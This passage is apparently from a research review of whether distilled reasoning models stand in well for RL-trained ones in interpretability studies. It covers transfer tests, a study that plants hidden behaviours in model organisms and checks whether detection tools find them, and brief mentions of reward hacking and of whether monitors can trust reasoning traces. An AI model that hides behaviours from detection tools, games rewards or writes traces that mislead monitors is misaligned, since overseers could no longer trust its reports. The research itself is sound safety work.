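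The researchers then trained the classifier on each model's traces and tested it on the other models' traces. They did the same with an older classifier that arranges the steps in a tree. The scores are macro F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, each balancing missed cases against false alarms. Flipping a coin would score about 50.

| Classifier | Trained on | Tested on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Tested on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Tested on MiMo-7B-RL |
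|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.0 | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| Graph | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.3 | 58.2 | 45.8 |
| Graph | MiMo-7B-RL | 60.7 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| Tree | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.4 | 56.5 | 46.6 |
| Tree | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.8 | 56.1 | 42.6 |
| Tree | MiMo-7B-RL | 56.6 | 52.3 | 42.9 |

For the two 7-billion-parameter models, Banfi and colleagues report that the graph classifier scored 60.7 when trained on MiMo's traces and tested on the distilled student's, but only 50.0 in the other direction. They conclude that RL produces structurally richer traces, with patterns that include those found in distilled traces.

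The table doesn't support this, because MiMo's traces are hard for any classifier. Even the classifier trained on them scores only 51.5 on them, and the student's classifier scores just 1.5 points lower. On the student's traces, MiMo's classifier scores 1.3 points lower than the student's own. Transfer is therefore about equally good in both directions. In one direction this means little, because MiMo's classifier barely beats chance on MiMo's own traces and so has little to transfer.

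Size seems to matter more than training method. Moving between the two students, which share a teacher and a training method, leads to a drop of 1.6 points in one direction and 4.7 in the other. The paper also estimates the share of steps that a model could have left out or put in a better order, which was 52.6% for the smaller student, 58.9% for MiMo and 35.5% for the larger student. By this measure, the smaller student is closer to MiMo, a model of the same size with different training, than to the larger student.

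This evidence is weak. Each of the three models has a different base model, so the effects of size can't be separated from those of pretraining. The differences between scores are also small, and the classifier's accuracy on the smaller student's traces had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across 11 random splits of the data. Banfi and colleagues describe MiMo-7B-RL as trained with "direct" RL, but that description needs checking against Xiaomi's own account before anyone treats the model as having had no imitation stage.

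### A replication that probably compared two students

A wrong label can undo a transfer test completely. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, studied how often a model can give the right answer before its trace contains it. They cut off traces at different points, made the model answer at once, and tested this in 11 languages on grade-school problems and on AIME. Their latent reasoning score is

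$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1-g(r)\big)\,dr$$

Here *r* is the fraction of the trace given to the model, *a* is the model's accuracy at that point, and *g* is the share of its correct answers that already appear in the given text. Suppose a model given half its trace gets 80% of problems right. If that text already contains the answer in a quarter of those cases, the point contributes 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6.

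Most of the experiments used R1-Distill models. The main findings were that latent reasoning is common on easy problems, is stronger in languages with plenty of training text, and largely disappears on AIME. To check that these weren't peculiar to distilled models, Liu and colleagues repeated the truncation tests on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and on a model they call Nemotron-32B, which they describe as RL-trained. These are the results on the grade-school problems, with each measure averaged over the length of the trace:

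| Model | Accuracy, English | Answer already visible, English | Latent reasoning score, English | Latent reasoning score, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Nemotron-32B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The researchers report that their main findings hold for all three models. This is fair for the instruction-tuned model, whose scores are close to the student's, which suggests that much of the latent reasoning was there without any training on R1's traces. The claim is hard to accept for Nemotron-32B. Its English score is about a fifth of the student's, and its highest score is for Swahili, so well-resourced languages no longer have an advantage on this measure, though they still do in plain accuracy.

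The experiment also doesn't seem to test RL. For Nemotron-32B, Liu and colleagues cite *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025), which describes how a team won a mathematics competition for AI models. The team used SFT alone, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B for six passes over 5.5 million examples, including 2.7 million reasoning traces from R1 and 0.5 million from QwQ-32B. Unless Liu and colleagues used a different Nemotron checkpoint, they compared two distilled models that share a base model and, for the most part, a teacher.

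Once the label is corrected, the result is a reason not to treat distilled models as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues noticed that Nemotron-32B often writes the right answer within the first fifth of its trace and then keeps reflecting. They present this as a trait of RL-trained models, but imitation alone can evidently produce it.

Trace length may explain part of the gap. R1-Distill's traces on these problems average about ten sentences in most languages, so the first tenth is about one sentence. If another model writes 100 sentences, its first tenth is ten sentences, which is enough to finish an easy problem. The score would then show little latent reasoning because the model had room to write out its answer in the first tenth.

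The paper's analysis of activations found that the models process other languages in much the same way as English. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this part of the study on Nemotron-32B, so the finding is untested on that model.

### "The Model Organism Lottery"

The best-controlled evidence on whether training method changes what researchers find inside a model comes from outside reasoning research. In AI safety, a *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately give an odd or harmful behaviour to test whether their tools detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in small models (about a billion parameters each) from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. One group of models treated false facts about baking cakes as true, another favoured Italian food, and the third brought up submarines whenever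 a conversation turned to military matters.

The researchers planted each behaviour in seven ways, producing 61 models. Some methods used SFT on example conversations or on documents that mention the behaviour, and others used DPO. The most realistic version added the behaviour to the data from OLMo's original DPO stage. The researchers then used these models, and others that had only been prompted to show the behaviour, as teachers for 96 distilled students. Each student came from the other model family, so it could learn only from the teacher's text.

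A behaviour that a model shows constantly should be easier to find inside it, whatever the training method. The researchers therefore adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points of a reference version. They matched each student to its teacher in the same way.

Large differences remained between directly trained models and students of trained teachers. One of the four tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to correct identification of the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in students. Although all the students learned by SFT on transcripts, the rate also varied with how their teachers had been trained. It was 28.9% for students whose teachers had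 learned from example conversations and 5.6% for those whose teachers had learned through DPO.

The ranking of the other methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the model family, and followed no simple rule. Shuffling the training data made little difference, at least for the cake-baking models, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gaps.

This work differs from reasoning training in that the planted behaviours are narrow, the models are tiny, and none of the methods is RLVR. The direction of the effect might not carry over either. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves obvious signs in a model because its data reads unnaturally, while a student learns from its teacher's ordinary responses. But R1's long, hesitant reasoning traces are unusual text for a Qwen or Llama model, so training on them could just as easily leave more obvious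 internal signs than RL does. The method does carry over: a transfer test should start with models matched on behaviour, because two models can behave alike and still produce very different results under an interpretability tool.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test would train at least three models from one base on the same questions: one by SFT on a teacher's traces, one by RL, and one by SFT followed by RL. Moshkov and colleagues released a dataset that would suit this well. About 190,000 of its 540,000 mathematics problems come with an answer taken from the forum where they were posted. The same problem could therefore supply a correct R1 trace for the SFT model and an automatic check for the RL model.

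If the budget allows a fourth model, the researchers should fine-tune it on the RL model's own correct answers, to separate the effect of imitation from the effect of R1's unusual text. They should also repeat each kind of training several times with different random seeds. Otherwise, they could mistake a quirk of one run for an effect of the method.

The three models should be about equally accurate when researchers examine their internals. The simplest way to achieve this is to save checkpoints often and choose one from each model so that their accuracies on a separate set of questions are similar. With one answer to each of 500 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about two points, so a close match requires several answers per question.

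A longer trace gives a model more chances to backtrack and gives the researcher more activations to average. Researchers could control for this by choosing checkpoints with similar trace lengths or by comparing only traces of similar length. But if RL shortens traces by removing needless backtracking, matching on length would hide part of what RL does, so researchers should report results both with and without matching.

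Researchers should predict the result before anyone looks at the RL model. The prediction should fix the experimental choices, including the layer, the steering strength, the tokens to average and the judge, as well as the size of effect that will count as success. Otherwise, a researcher who tries enough combinations on the RL model will probably find one that appears to work.

### A backtracking direction, worked through

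The backtracking vector that Ward and colleagues found in R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a good candidate for such a test. Because the new models would share a base, a vector from one can go straight into another. The experiment could run like this:

1. *Label the behaviour.* A judge with examples in each model's style marks every backtracking sentence in a few hundred traces from each model, and human readers check a sample.
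2. *Build the vectors.* The researchers compute a vector from the SFT model's traces by Ward and colleagues' method, choosing the layer on this model alone. They then build a vector at the same layer from the RL model's traces, and another from the combined model's.
3. *Set the strength.* They tune it on separate questions and express it relative to the typical size of each model's activations, since training may have changed that size.
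4. *Swap the vectors.* They add every vector to every model, including the base. For comparison, they also add random vectors of the same size and a vector for ordinary deduction.
5. *Measure the result.* They record how many sentences backtrack, and how often the model catches an arithmetic error planted in a half-finished solution. The second measure shows whether the extra backtracking is of any use.

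A researcher might predict that the SFT model's vector will at least double the share of sentences that backtrack in the RL model, and that random vectors won't. Stating the measure in advance matters. Suppose the vector raises the share from 12% to 30% in the SFT model and from 4% to 10% in the RL model. Both shares grow by a factor of 2.5, but the increase is 18 percentage points in the SFT model and six in the RL model. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either a clean transfer or an effect a third of the size.

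If the prediction holds, the distilled model was a good guide to this direction. If it fails but the RL model's own vector works, the general claim that a direction controls backtracking has transferred, but the particular direction hasn't. If no vector works even though the RL model backtracks unprompted, RL may have produced backtracking in some other way, or one vector at one layer may be too crude to capture it. If the RL model almost never backtracks, it would provide too few examples to build a vector, so the test would need a different base model or harder questions.

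The combined model is the most relevant to frontier systems, which probably have mixed training histories. If the SFT model's vector still works after RL, distilled models are a reasonable place to look for such vectors, even if models trained by RL from base turn out to differ.

### Olmo 3 and other open releases

Researchers can run a cheaper version of this test without training anything. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the release, which includes the training data, the code and checkpoints from every stage. The reasoning models went through SFT on traces, mostly from QwQ-32B and R1, then DPO, then RL. These are some of the 7-billion-parameter model's scores:

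| Benchmark | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

The three versions score within three points of one another on MATH, so a researcher who uses those problems is already comparing models of roughly equal accuracy. Testing a backtracking vector from the SFT version on the other two would show whether the finding holds after later training. Without the DPO version, a researcher couldn't tell whether a change between the SFT and final versions came from DPO or from the training after it.

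The 32-billion-parameter models also allow a comparison of short and long RL. The team trained Olmo 3 Think for 750 RL steps, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. If a vector works after 750 steps but fails after 2,300, that would be good evidence that long RL gradually moves a model away from its imitation stage.

Olmo 3 also includes RL-Zero, a set of 7-billion-parameter models trained by RL directly from the base model. Together with the SFT version, they come close to the three-model design, but with two flaws. First, the stages used different questions, with about 2.3 million examples for SFT, roughly 100,000 prompts for the main RL stage, and a separate set for RL-Zero. Second, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included reasoning traces late in the base model's training, so even RL-Zero had seen some before RL began. The intermediate checkpoints partly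 address this, because researchers can check whether a backtracking direction existed before the base model reached that data.

Researchers can run narrower tests on other releases, including Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models and the three models built on Qwen2.5-32B (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and QwQ-32B). Those three differ in more than training method, so a finding that holds across them would be more informative than one that doesn't.

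### Choosing a proxy

For now, the right proxy depends on the question, and the evidence behind the choice is often indirect.

| Research question | Suitable proxy | Evidence for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| How does a distilled model that people use behave? | That model itself | Jia and colleagues found a 35-point gap between two distilled models in how often they acknowledged a hint |
| Which sentences in a long trace decide the answer? | A distilled model, with a repeat on a mixed-recipe model | Bogdan and colleagues' method needs only text, so a repeat is easy, but their own results cover one student |
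| Which features does reasoning training add? | An SFT model and an RL model from the same base | Shi and colleagues found more new features after SFT than after RL on the same questions, though at different learning rates |
| Does a model reuse its base model's abilities? | A model trained by RL from base, beside a student with the same base | Venhoff and colleagues recovered 60% of the gap for one and 15% for the other, with a method that could have missed abilities |
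| How many different approaches does a model try? | A model with the same sequence of SFT and RL as the target | Matsutani and colleagues found that distillation increased the variety of correct solutions and RL reduced it |
| Can a monitor rely on the trace? | Several models, including one with rewards like the target's | Young found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9% among models that weren't purely distilled |
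| How does a model decide to refuse? | A model with documented safety training like the target's | Yamaguchi and colleagues found that decisions formed at different speeds, but the models differed in more than training method |
| How does reward hacking begin? | A model in RL training, with saved checkpoints | Students never receive a reward; there seems to be no direct comparison yet |
| Can a tool find a hidden behaviour? | Several models that acquired it in different ways, including students | Szablewski and colleagues found rates of 41.1% and 16.3% at similar strengths of behaviour, in very small models |
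| What does RL change after imitation? | Olmo 3 Think after SFT, DPO and RL | Ettinger and colleagues released every stage, but the stages used different prompts |
| How do frontier systems reason? | The largest mixed-recipe model the budget allows | Weak: most frontier recipes are secret, and the main support is QwQ-32B's resemblance to distilled models in one steering experiment |
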